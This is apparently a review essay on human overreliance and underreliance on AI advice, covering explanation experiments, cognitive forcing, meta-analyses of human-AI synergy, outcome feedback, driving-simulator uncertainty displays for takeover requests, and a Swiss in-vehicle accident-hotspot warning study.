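In the recordings, some people rejected a prediction because they already had a strong hunch about the answer. Others disagreed with the weight the AI had given to a feature, or suspected that it couldn't handle this kind of case. The examples helped people judge whether it could, because an AI that has just been wrong about two similar people is probably unreliable on this one. The examples also interfered less with people's own thinking than a list of features did.

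The study had 26 participants, most of them familiar with machine learning, so its results are only suggestive. Chen and colleagues also mention an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than lists of features, though that experiment used a different kind of example. Whether an example includes the correct answer may matter a lot, because an example that does gives the user new information about the AI's record, which a list of influential features doesn't.

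Explanations therefore seem to reduce overreliance when people can quickly compare them with something whose correctness doesn't depend on the AI, such as the walls of a maze, a reference image or the right answer to a similar case. But this isn't always enough. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, participants could have compared the chart with the CV in front of them, but the charts still drew them towards the wrong scores.

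### Wrong reasons for right answers

The experiments described so far measured decisions that people made with the AI's help. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) also tested what people could do afterwards without it. Its 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first 12 buildings with one of four kinds of help, then six more on their own. Some participants saw explanations that described the wrong features for the style the AI had named, so the AI could name the right style but give the wrong reasons for it.

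| Help with the first 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

During the first part, people given wrong explanations rejected correct advice more often than the other groups, which is one of the dangers Fok and Weld described.

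Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task by themselves. The test scores only partly support this. People who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). They scored only two points lower than people who had seen advice alone, and 12 points higher than people who had worked without AI. These figures suggest that people who saw wrong explanations missed a possible benefit of explanations but still learned most of what others learned from advice alone.

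Participants' written answers give better evidence of harm. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Those who had seen wrong explanations averaged 55%, compared with 62% for those who had seen only advice, a difference that was significant after correction. They classified buildings about as well but were worse at describing what distinguishes the styles. This could matter for anyone who has to justify a decision or teach the task to a colleague. An employer would also have trouble noticing the problem, because the AI's advice was right and the decisions looked fine.

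### Making people think first

If people can check an answer but don't, a designer can try to make them. One way is cognitive forcing, which adds a step that encourages deliberate thought, such as having users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, or making them wait.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several such steps. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, the steps made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the design its users preferred would therefore tend to pick one that left them more prone to error.

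The maze example shows why a delay might help. Someone who has to wait ten seconds before accepting an answer can trace a highlighted path during the wait without spending extra time. But the delay would do little for someone with the 40-second written description, who would still be better off accepting the answer after the wait.

Some experiments measure reliance by asking participants for a first answer, as Matschak and colleagues did with car prices. Asking for that answer is itself a mild form of forcing. Ordinary chatbots don't do this, so their users may rely on wrong answers more than such experiments suggest.

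*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) proposes that an assistant should add friction only when the user trusts it too much. In the experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

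The researchers then varied what the AI did at these moments, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group:

- **Supporting reasons when trust was below 5.** These reduced underreliance at low-trust moments by 13–31%.
- **Reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.** These reduced overreliance at high-trust moments by 10–23%.
- **A ten-second pause before the final decision when trust was above 8.** This also reduced overreliance, though Srinivasan and Thomason tested it only on the science questions.
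- **An "AI is thinking" message when trust was below 5.** Ten seconds of this didn't help, so a delay by itself doesn't seem to win people over.

Showing the same explanations on every problem helped less, and showing supporting reasons on every case made the doctors' decisions less accurate. The same explanation can therefore correct one user's error and cause another's, depending on what each was already inclined to do.

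The groups were small, and the main comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust. Explanations can change how much people trust the AI, so the people with low or high trust may have differed between groups. The method also depends on knowing the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for it after every problem, which few users of a real product would tolerate. They also tried several ways of estimating it from people's behaviour, but none was accurate enough to identify when trust was too low or too high.

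## Meta-analyses of explanations and confidence displays

Many of the experiments in the previous sections had 20 to 50 people in each group, too few to detect a small benefit, and most tested one task with one system. A meta-analysis pools the results of such experiments to estimate the average effect and whether it is larger in some kinds of experiment.

### How a meta-analysis measures synergy

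To combine experiments, researchers need a common scale, because one experiment may measure the percentage of right answers and another the error in a price estimate. They usually use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between participants), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

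To measure synergy, researchers compare people working with an AI to whichever of the two does better alone:

g = (score of people with AI − score of the better partner alone) ÷ standard deviation

They can also calculate g for the gain over unaided people, and the two results can have opposite signs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate this with two of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks:

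| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people spot fake reviews, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the effect size g would be +1.4 compared with unaided people and −0.4 compared with the AI. In the bird task, people with AI did better than both unaided people and the AI alone.

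Negative synergy doesn't always mean that the AI should work alone. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the tool helps the doctor. A person may also catch rare errors that would do great harm, even though catching them hardly affects average accuracy.

### Comparing experiments with and without each display

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and people with AI. They found 74 studies containing 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes because one experiment may test several displays or measure performance in several ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

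Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to synergy:

| Display | Synergy with it | Synergy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −0.25 (142 effect sizes) | −0.21 (228) |
| Confidence | −0.12 (101) | −0.29 (269) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to other factors. That seems premature for confidence displays. The difference of 0.17 favours showing confidence, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the benefit is real. The analysis also compares experiments that had different tasks and participants, so a benefit could go unnoticed if researchers tended to add confidence displays to harder tasks. And it doesn't separate accurate confidence figures from inaccurate ones, although Li and colleagues found that people gained less from advice when the figures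 were too high or too low.

The relative ability of people and AI mattered much more. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may also arise because, when an AI is far more accurate than its users, most of the AI's answers that they change will have been right.

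In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In one exception, by Hemmer and colleagues, the software used its confidence scores to divide the work instead of showing them to users. It classified an image itself if it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and otherwise gave the image to a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This is only one experiment, but it suggests a confidence score can be useful even if no user has to interpret it.

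Few of these experiments used chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

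This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.002). These gains may have come simply from people accepting more answers from a better system, as in the early experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The paper reports no such link between explanations and synergy. It describes the analysis as exploratory because it tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons.

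### What explanations add to AI advice

A better test is to give two groups in the same experiment AI advice, but give only one of them explanations as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gave the first pooled estimate of this kind. It covered 11 such comparisons from nine articles and found an average benefit from explanations of 0.07. The interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so explanations might have helped a little, made no difference or done some harm.

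*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers three times as many articles, all testing classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. In experiments with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be less than one extra right answer in 100. Advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

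Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Two common problems were that researchers didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups and that they excluded some participants after assigning them. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as low risk and only four as high risk.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to advice |
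|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). This is consistent with weak methods exaggerating the benefits of explanations. However, the largest figure comes from very few studies, and Haag didn't find the same trend when comparing explained advice with no help.

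Haag also compared three types of explanation and found no significant differences between them. Showing which features influenced the AI had an average effect of 0.11, and showing similar past cases had an effect of 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, such as "this loan would have been approved if the applicant earned $5,000 more", had an effect of −0.02.

This doesn't settle Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. The first type includes both heatmaps like those in the Siemens factory, which were easy to check, and highlighted words in reviews, which are not. Grouping explanations by how easily people could check them might reveal larger differences.

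These averages measure only accuracy, so they could also miss an increase in overreliance like the one in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

### Outcome feedback

Participants in most of these experiments never found out which of their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this may be why the results are so disappointing. An explanation may contain a clue to the AI's errors that people can learn to use only if they are told the correct answer after each decision (outcome feedback).

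Suppose an X-ray tool misreads 10 of 50 images. It highlights a patch near the collarbone on eight of those 10, but on only two of the 40 it reads correctly. A doctor who learns the confirmed diagnosis after each image can discover that a highlight there usually means an error. Without that feedback, the doctor may notice that the tool sometimes highlights the collarbone but can't tell whether those readings are less accurate.

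Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session with 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies gave feedback, according to the paper's text (its table lists 11 publications), and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues then estimated average synergy with and without feedback:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
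|---|---|---|
| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Experiments without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |

Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true average, according to the statistical model. Explanations without feedback were clearly associated with negative synergy. Explanations with feedback tended to be associated with positive synergy, but the range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

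These results weaken the case against explanations. Of the 172 effect sizes from experiments with explanations, 148 came from people who got no feedback, so the poor average mostly reflects people who had little chance to learn how useful the explanations were. It may not hold for people who see the results of their decisions.

The results can't show that feedback makes explanations useful, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that mattered more. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on just 24 effect sizes, and the paper's table lists only five publications that included both.

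Two of those five give reasons for doubt. In Bansal and colleagues' paper, people and the AI were evenly matched, which makes synergy easier to achieve, and synergy appeared with or without explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues' paper had the worst result for explanations among the comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues pooled.

Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other feature of the experiments, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But adjusting for whether people or the AI performed better, for example, doesn't account for the size of the gap between them. Berger and colleagues call the results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

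### Experiments that vary feedback

A few experiments outside the 74 studies have done this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for right or wrong answers. People who got feedback followed consistently right chatbots 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of telling good advice from bad.

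Students learned slowly even with feedback. In the first experiment, some students had four conversations with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer, and they found out the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 61% of them still switched to the chatbot's answer. The researchers had chosen a question for each student that the student was unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

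Another of the experiments compared these conversations with bare answers. The conversations were more persuasive, but a good track record didn't increase people's reliance on them significantly more than it increased reliance on bare answers. This doesn't support the idea that feedback is especially useful when the AI gives reasons. However, the chatbot was arguing for an assigned position, so its arguments may have contained fewer useful clues than an honest explanation would.

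*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) varied feedback and explanations. In two experiments, feedback led people to move further towards the AI's predictions. Explanations had a smaller effect, which depended on how the researchers calculated this movement. Greater reliance isn't by itself evidence that people learned when to trust the AI.

Feedback isn't always enough to make confidence displays useful. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, workers learned the right answer after every case, but seeing the AI's confidence didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate.

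Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or incomplete. A doctor may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. A hospital could let doctors practise with an AI tool on old X-rays with known diagnoses, much as Mozannar and colleagues did with photographs of traffic lights. They could learn how useful the tool's explanations are before using it on patients, but only for the kinds of image included in the practice set.

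## Driving simulator studies of uncertainty displays

In most of the experiments so far, people saw an AI's answer and had time to decide whether to accept it. A self-driving car acts without the driver's approval, and the driver may be reading when the car encounters something it can't handle. Researchers study these situations in simulators, where the driver sits in front of a projected road and nobody gets hurt if the automation fails.

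### The task and the measurements

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, divides driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may do something else but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the dashboard. Most of the studies below assume level 3.

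In a typical session, the driver solves puzzles on a tablet while the car follows a motorway. The car then approaches an obstacle, such as a stopped vehicle, and asks the driver to take over. Designers add an uncertainty display to prepare the driver before this takeover request. The display is like a confidence figure, but it describes the car's current ability to drive safely and changes with the conditions.

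Eye-tracking glasses record how long the driver looks at the road, the tablet and the display. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first movement of the steering wheel or pedals. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's approach speed, and its lowest value shows how close the driver came to a crash.

At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it would reach a stopped vehicle 219 metres ahead in seven seconds. If the driver keeps that speed and changes lanes 62 metres from the vehicle, the minimum time to collision is about two seconds. A slower takeover can be safer, because a driver who grabs the wheel after one second may swerve into a car in the next lane, when a second more might have allowed time to check that the lane was free.

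Many experimenters give drivers seven seconds' notice, often citing an early experiment in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared two lead times for drivers using a tablet computer.

### Two early demonstrations

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a schematic face that looked uncertain when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had this symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers who didn't. They also seemed more aware of the traffic and knew more about how the system could fail.

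Drivers with the symbol also trusted the automation more, even though they saw repeated signs that it was fallible. Perhaps knowing when to worry let them relax the rest of the time. Li and colleagues found that people trusted an AI less when warned that its confidence figures were too low, but that warning applied to every answer, so people couldn't use it to decide which ones to doubt.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without them, yet took over faster. A good display should achieve this, because drivers can do other things while the automation is working well and still take over promptly when necessary. However, they also depend on the bars being accurate.

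### A heartbeat on the dashboard

Kunze and colleagues tried a display with more human associations. It showed a beating heart and its rate, which ranged from 50 beats a minute when the car was driving well to 140 when it was very uncertain. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

Thirty-four people took part, some with the display and some without. They searched for shapes on a tablet while the car drove at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Simulated fog came and went, and the heart rate shown on the display changed with it, since fog can interfere with a car's sensors. Towards the end, in thick fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle and signalled the driver to take over, giving them seven seconds to do so.

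Drivers who had the heartbeat display steered less violently and kept a minimum time to collision of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it. They took over in 2.1 seconds and the others in 2.4, but the difference wasn't significant, so they seem to have responded better rather than sooner. The stopped vehicle was 219 metres away when the takeover request came, and drivers could see only about 91 metres, so both groups had to start reacting before they could see the vehicle.

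In the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the preceding 40 seconds. The other drivers hardly changed where they looked. Drivers with the display also gave more correct answers when the experimenters paused the simulation to ask about the surrounding traffic.

All the drivers could see the fog through the windscreen, but only those with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as visibility fell. The others may not have known that fog affects the car's sensors, or may not have looked up often enough to think about it. The display therefore helped by connecting the fog to the car's limits, as a warning about blurred images would for an X-ray tool.

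However, drivers with the display spent about 12% of their time before the request looking at it, solved fewer puzzles even in clear weather, and reported more effort. In interviews, they said they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would make this effort for long in a car that nearly always drives safely.

### Moving the display out of the way

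A light or vibration could spare drivers these checks, but only if they can tell its levels apart without looking straight at it. Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*, tested this with 25 people who looked at a tablet while a strip of lights changed beside it. People could barely distinguish some neighbouring levels of brightness. They could easily tell where on the strip the light was, but didn't find its position a logical sign of uncertainty. They found colour more logical. Pulsing was the most disruptive, which makes it suitable for urgent messages.

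Even when a display uses clear signals, drivers may not understand what they mean. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) reports that trial participants in a related experiment struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability. The researchers therefore asked the 46 people in the main experiment to sort pictures by "urgency" instead. Participants sorted the colours by urgency very consistently, but this doesn't show that they knew what the car was unsure about.

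Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, then compared the heartbeat with a strip of lights on top of the centre console. The strip changed colour and grew longer as uncertainty rose, and vibrations in the seat marked the change to the highest level. Twenty-four people used both displays, half starting with each, and faced one takeover with each. Here are the results beside those of the earlier experiment:

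| | No display (earlier experiment) | Heartbeat (earlier experiment) | Heartbeat (24 drivers) | Lights and vibration (same 24 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Takeover time | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Greatest sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The 24 drivers kept a significantly longer time to collision with the lights and vibration than with the heartbeat. The difference in takeover time could be due to chance (p = 0.09). At the highest level of uncertainty, drivers looked at the lights 1% of the time and at the heartbeat 8% of the time. They looked at the road 45% of the time with the lights and 32% with the heartbeat. They also reported less effort with the lights, and 20 of them preferred the lights. One driver said that it was easy to notice more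 light, but that they could miss a new number.

Everyone in the second experiment drove with a display, so it can't directly measure how much the lights improve on having no display. Comparing the 3.5 seconds with the 1.6 seconds in the first experiment would be misleading. Each of the 24 drivers met a stopped vehicle twice and had good reason to expect the second one.

The lights and vibration differed from the heartbeat display in several ways, so it is also unclear which feature helped. The vibration may have worked only as an early alarm. If so, a single buzz before the takeover request might work as well as a display with four levels. The earlier experiment doesn't settle this either, because the heartbeat display's red flash was also an alarm.

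Head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, are another way to try to avoid extra glances. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three designs for guiding gaze back to the road while the driver is doing something else. Even if a design does this, the takeover may not be safe, because a driver can look towards the road without noticing what matters.

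### Separate warnings for steering and speed

A single uncertainty figure doesn't show the driver what might go wrong. If the car can't detect the lane markings, its steering may fail while its speed control works normally. Separate warnings for each function could help the driver prepare, and could keep doubts about the steering from making the driver distrust the car's other functions.

Kunze tested two uncertainty displays with 20 drivers. One had a single symbol for the whole system, and the other had separate symbols for steering and speed. A symbol turned red and shook when uncertainty was high. The system then failed without a takeover request, either at the start of a bend or behind another vehicle on a straight road, with four seconds left before a collision. Drivers had no other task and knew they had to watch the road.

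Separate symbols made no significant difference to takeovers overall. In the bend, the average minimum time to collision was 1.4 seconds with separate symbols and 1.2 seconds with a single one. On the straight road, it was 2.3 seconds with either display. One worry was that drivers would take over only the function shown in red and forget the other, but this happened equally often with both displays, in six of 20 takeovers.

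In the published account of the work, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report that the effect depended on driving experience and that less experienced drivers benefited most. This is compatible with no average effect, because a benefit for novices can disappear in an average that includes drivers who gain nothing. The analysis in Kunze's thesis adjusts for experience but doesn't test whether experience changes the display's effect. With only 20 drivers, splitting them by experience leaves very small groups, so the finding needs repeating.

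Half the drivers preferred separate symbols, eight preferred a single one and two were undecided. Some said the extra detail helped them understand the system, while others called it unnecessary or said it gave them more to process. The evidence of added workload comes from these interviews rather than from a direct measurement. Kunze suggests letting drivers choose how much detail they see, but they may prefer the design that helps them least, as Buçinca and colleagues found with delays and other forcing steps.

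### Knowing about the car but not the traffic

A driver who knows exactly what the car can do may still be unprepared for what other drivers do next. If a lorry pulls in ahead of the car in front, that car will probably brake. An attentive driver can prepare before it brakes, while a driver waiting for a takeover request may not.

He, Kanaan and Donmez studied this at level 2 automation in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*. Their 48 drivers, half of them novices, used a car that kept its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. They could also do a word-matching task on a screen and earned a small bonus for doing it while driving safely. Sixteen drivers had a display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another 16 also saw takeover requests and information about what the automation could handle. The last 16 saw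 all this plus information about surrounding traffic.

| Display | Preparation for conflicts, compared with the basic display | Safety when the driver had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | Lowest |
| With takeover requests and the automation's capability | Less | Middle |
| With traffic information as well | More | Highest |

Drivers whose display showed the automation's capability but not the traffic paid less attention to signs of trouble on the road. He and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on the display. But when these drivers had to act, they kept a larger minimum gap (in seconds of travel) to the vehicle ahead than drivers with the basic display. The takeover requests seem to have more than made up for their being less prepared.

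That would be less likely if the car failed to issue a request. In Meyer's terms, these drivers were relying on the car's silence, and they would have had less chance of noticing on their own that it had failed to warn them. The traffic information reduced this danger by giving them evidence about the road as well as the car. This information would be harder to provide outside a simulator because some of it would have to come from other vehicles or roadside equipment.

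### Reasons for a takeover request

A car can also tell the driver why it is asking them to take over. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) tested how much detail these requests should include. The 225 participants watched a one-minute video of a drive towards roadworks. One group saw no takeover request. Each of the other eight groups saw a request at one of four levels of detail, with or without spoken messages. The simplest request only asked the driver to take over, the next added the reason, and the more detailed ones gave facts such as the speed limit or highlighted objects on the road.

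Afterwards, people answered four questions about the scene, such as how many people were at the roadworks and the colour of the vehicle in front. People who saw a request without further details got 1.1 to 1.2 questions right on average, and adding the reason made almost no difference. People who saw no request averaged 1.7, and the groups with highlighted objects averaged 1.7 and 1.8. None of the differences between individual groups was significant, so we can't conclude that a brief request made people less aware, but there was no sign that it made them more aware.

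People who saw the simplest request without speech were nevertheless more confident that they could have taken over than those who saw no request (4.4 against 3.2 on a five-point scale). This resembles the experiments in which explanations made people feel they understood an AI without helping them catch its errors.

When asked about the speed limit, only 8% of one group that saw the reason for the takeover request knew it, compared with 64% of a group whose display included the limit. Some of the participants' awareness evidently came from reading facts on the display, which doesn't mean that a driver will notice anything else. The study also has limited bearing on uncertainty displays, because its messages concerned the coming takeover rather than the car's uncertainty. Its participants only watched a video, so the researchers couldn't see whether any message led to safer driving.

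Naming the hazard in a warning may slow drivers down. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which a warning of fog made drivers more comfortable but lengthened their takeovers. Drivers might have spent the extra time reading the message or looking for the danger. Takeover time alone doesn't show which, and only looking for the danger would be likely to make the drive safer.

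### Alerting drivers before the request

Drivers have more time to use the reason for a takeover if they learn it before they have to take over. Colley and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a strip of lights showed hazards and planned manoeuvres throughout the drive. Drivers took over better with this strip than with lights that showed only the takeover request.

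*Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores vibrations that inform drivers about road conditions while they are busy with something else. Like the seat vibrations in Kunze's experiment, these leave drivers' eyes free, but they convey road conditions instead of the car's uncertainty. A driver who learns that the road is slippery has a reason to be careful even if the automation is working perfectly.

Experiments are also beginning to test the parts of a takeover request separately. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), drivers approached roadworks in a high-fidelity simulator and took over by pressing the brake. The researchers varied how early the request came and used eight formats, which combined two kinds of beep, sound with or without a large text banner, and wording with or without information about the risk. This design can help show whether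 drivers benefit from knowing the risk or just from a louder, earlier warning, which Kunze's comparison of the heartbeat with lights and vibration couldn't show.

Early information matters most when the car makes a mistake without detecting it and so issues no takeover request, which researchers call a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) addresses this problem with interfaces that help drivers anticipate what will happen. For instance, a car could show its planned path so that the driver can compare it with the road. If the path runs into a parked lorry, the driver can see that it is wrong even if the car has detected no uncertainty.

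### Danger, months of use and false reassurance

Simulators let researchers repeat a near-crash under identical conditions, but drivers know that they can't be hurt. This could make them careless or encourage them to try manoeuvres that they would avoid on a real motorway. They also know that someone is watching and that something will probably happen. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment had just spent 30 to 40 minutes practising, including several emergencies. Those without a display may therefore have been more alert than ordinary commuters, so the experiment could understate how much a display would help.

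Other studies put years' worth of failures into one visit. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver faced nine takeovers, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, so drivers had little time to become bored or absorbed in something else. This is a sensible way to measure how people take over, but it provides little evidence about drivers who last took over eight months ago.

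Months of use could also change how drivers respond to the display. Suppose a commuter meets fog twice a week, and the car requests a takeover in fog once a year. The display will show high uncertainty about 100 times for each takeover request. The commuter might reasonably decide that the display isn't worth looking up from an email for, or might habituate and stop noticing it. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how quickly either would happen, which is one reason to test warnings on real roads.

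The displays were also more accurate than a real one would be. In Kunze's experiments with fog, the uncertainty level followed the simulated weather exactly, and the car failed only when the level was high. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and Ovadia and colleagues found that neural networks can assign high confidence to predictions about inputs unlike anything in their training data. If a car met an unfamiliar obstacle on a clear day, the heart on the display might keep beating at 50. A driver who had learned to look up only when it sped up would then be looking at the tablet instead of the road.

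## Field evidence on warnings in real use

Field studies can show how people respond to warnings during ordinary work and travel, but researchers often can't tell what people would have done without the warning.

### Accident hotspots on Swiss roads

The most direct test of warnings about dangerous places comes from Ryder, Gahr and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing traffic accidents with in-vehicle decision support systems*. They used a clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, to find hotspots in police records of more than 266,000 road accidents in Switzerland between 2011 and 2015. A location counted as part of a hotspot if at least ten accidents had happened within 15 metres of it over the five years. The researchers chose the ten-accident threshold with experts from a motoring club, and the 15-metre radius because the resulting clusters didn't spread across several roads. They found 1,608 hotspots.

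Software then chose a warning for each hotspot. If more than half the accidents there involved the same kind of road user, such as cyclists, the warning named it. Otherwise, the software looked for a shared cause, such as speeding, and then for a shared type of place, such as a roundabout. If the accidents had none of these in common, the driver got a general caution. The warning appeared silently on a smartphone up to 15 seconds before the driver reached the hotspot and stayed until the driver had passed it.

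This method counts accidents without adjusting for traffic. A busy city junction can have more accidents than a blind bend on a quiet road, even if each driver is in more danger at the bend. Some hotspots may therefore be places where an individual driver has little reason to take extra care.

For the test, 57 professional drivers from one company used the system for four weeks and drove over 170,000 km. All were men and drove similar cars. The researchers randomly assigned 30 of them to see the warnings, while the other 27 drove with the same equipment but saw none.

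Accidents are too rare to count in a study of this size, so the researchers recorded braking. A device plugged into each car showed whether it slowed by more than 2 metres per second every second while crossing a hotspot. The drivers crossed hotspots 24,419 times, and they braked this hard on about one crossing in seven:

| Text of the warning for the hotspot | Hard braking, drivers without warnings | Hard braking, drivers with warnings |
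|---|---|---|
| Control speed | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Dangerous crossroad | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| Rear-end collisions | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Disregarding traffic light | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| All hotspots | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The overall difference was not significant. The differences between kinds of hotspot are also weak evidence, because the two groups drove different routes and so crossed different junctions.

Ryder and colleagues did find that the more often drivers had seen the warning for a hotspot, the less likely they were to brake hard there. The odds of hard braking fell by about 11% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of warnings, which is a little less than a tripling of warnings if the study used natural logarithms. Adjusting for the car's speed reduced the drop to about 8%. The researchers conclude that drivers learn from repeated warnings.

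A simpler explanation is that people drive more smoothly through junctions they know. If so, the analysis would show an improvement with repeated warnings even if the warnings did nothing, because it counted repeat visits only for the drivers who saw warnings. A warned driver's early visits would also look worse than an unwarned driver's average visit. The estimates lean that way, though not significantly. Once the analysis includes the number of warnings, the odds of hard braking at the start are about 12% higher with warnings than without. Comparing both groups on, say, their tenth visit to a hotspot would separate the two explanations.

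Drivers who scored higher on agreeableness, a trait linked to cooperation, improved more. But the researchers tested five traits and several age groups with only 30 warned drivers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Hard braking is an imperfect measure of danger, because a driver who notices a cyclist thanks to a warning may be right to brake hard. Ryder's doctoral thesis, *Improving Driver Safety* (2018), gives some support for the measure, since places with more heavy braking in the company's cars also tended to have more crashes. The thesis also covers a longer study of 72 drivers over 18 weeks, and again reports no immediate effect but an improvement over time. This study comes from the same project, so it isn't an independent replication.

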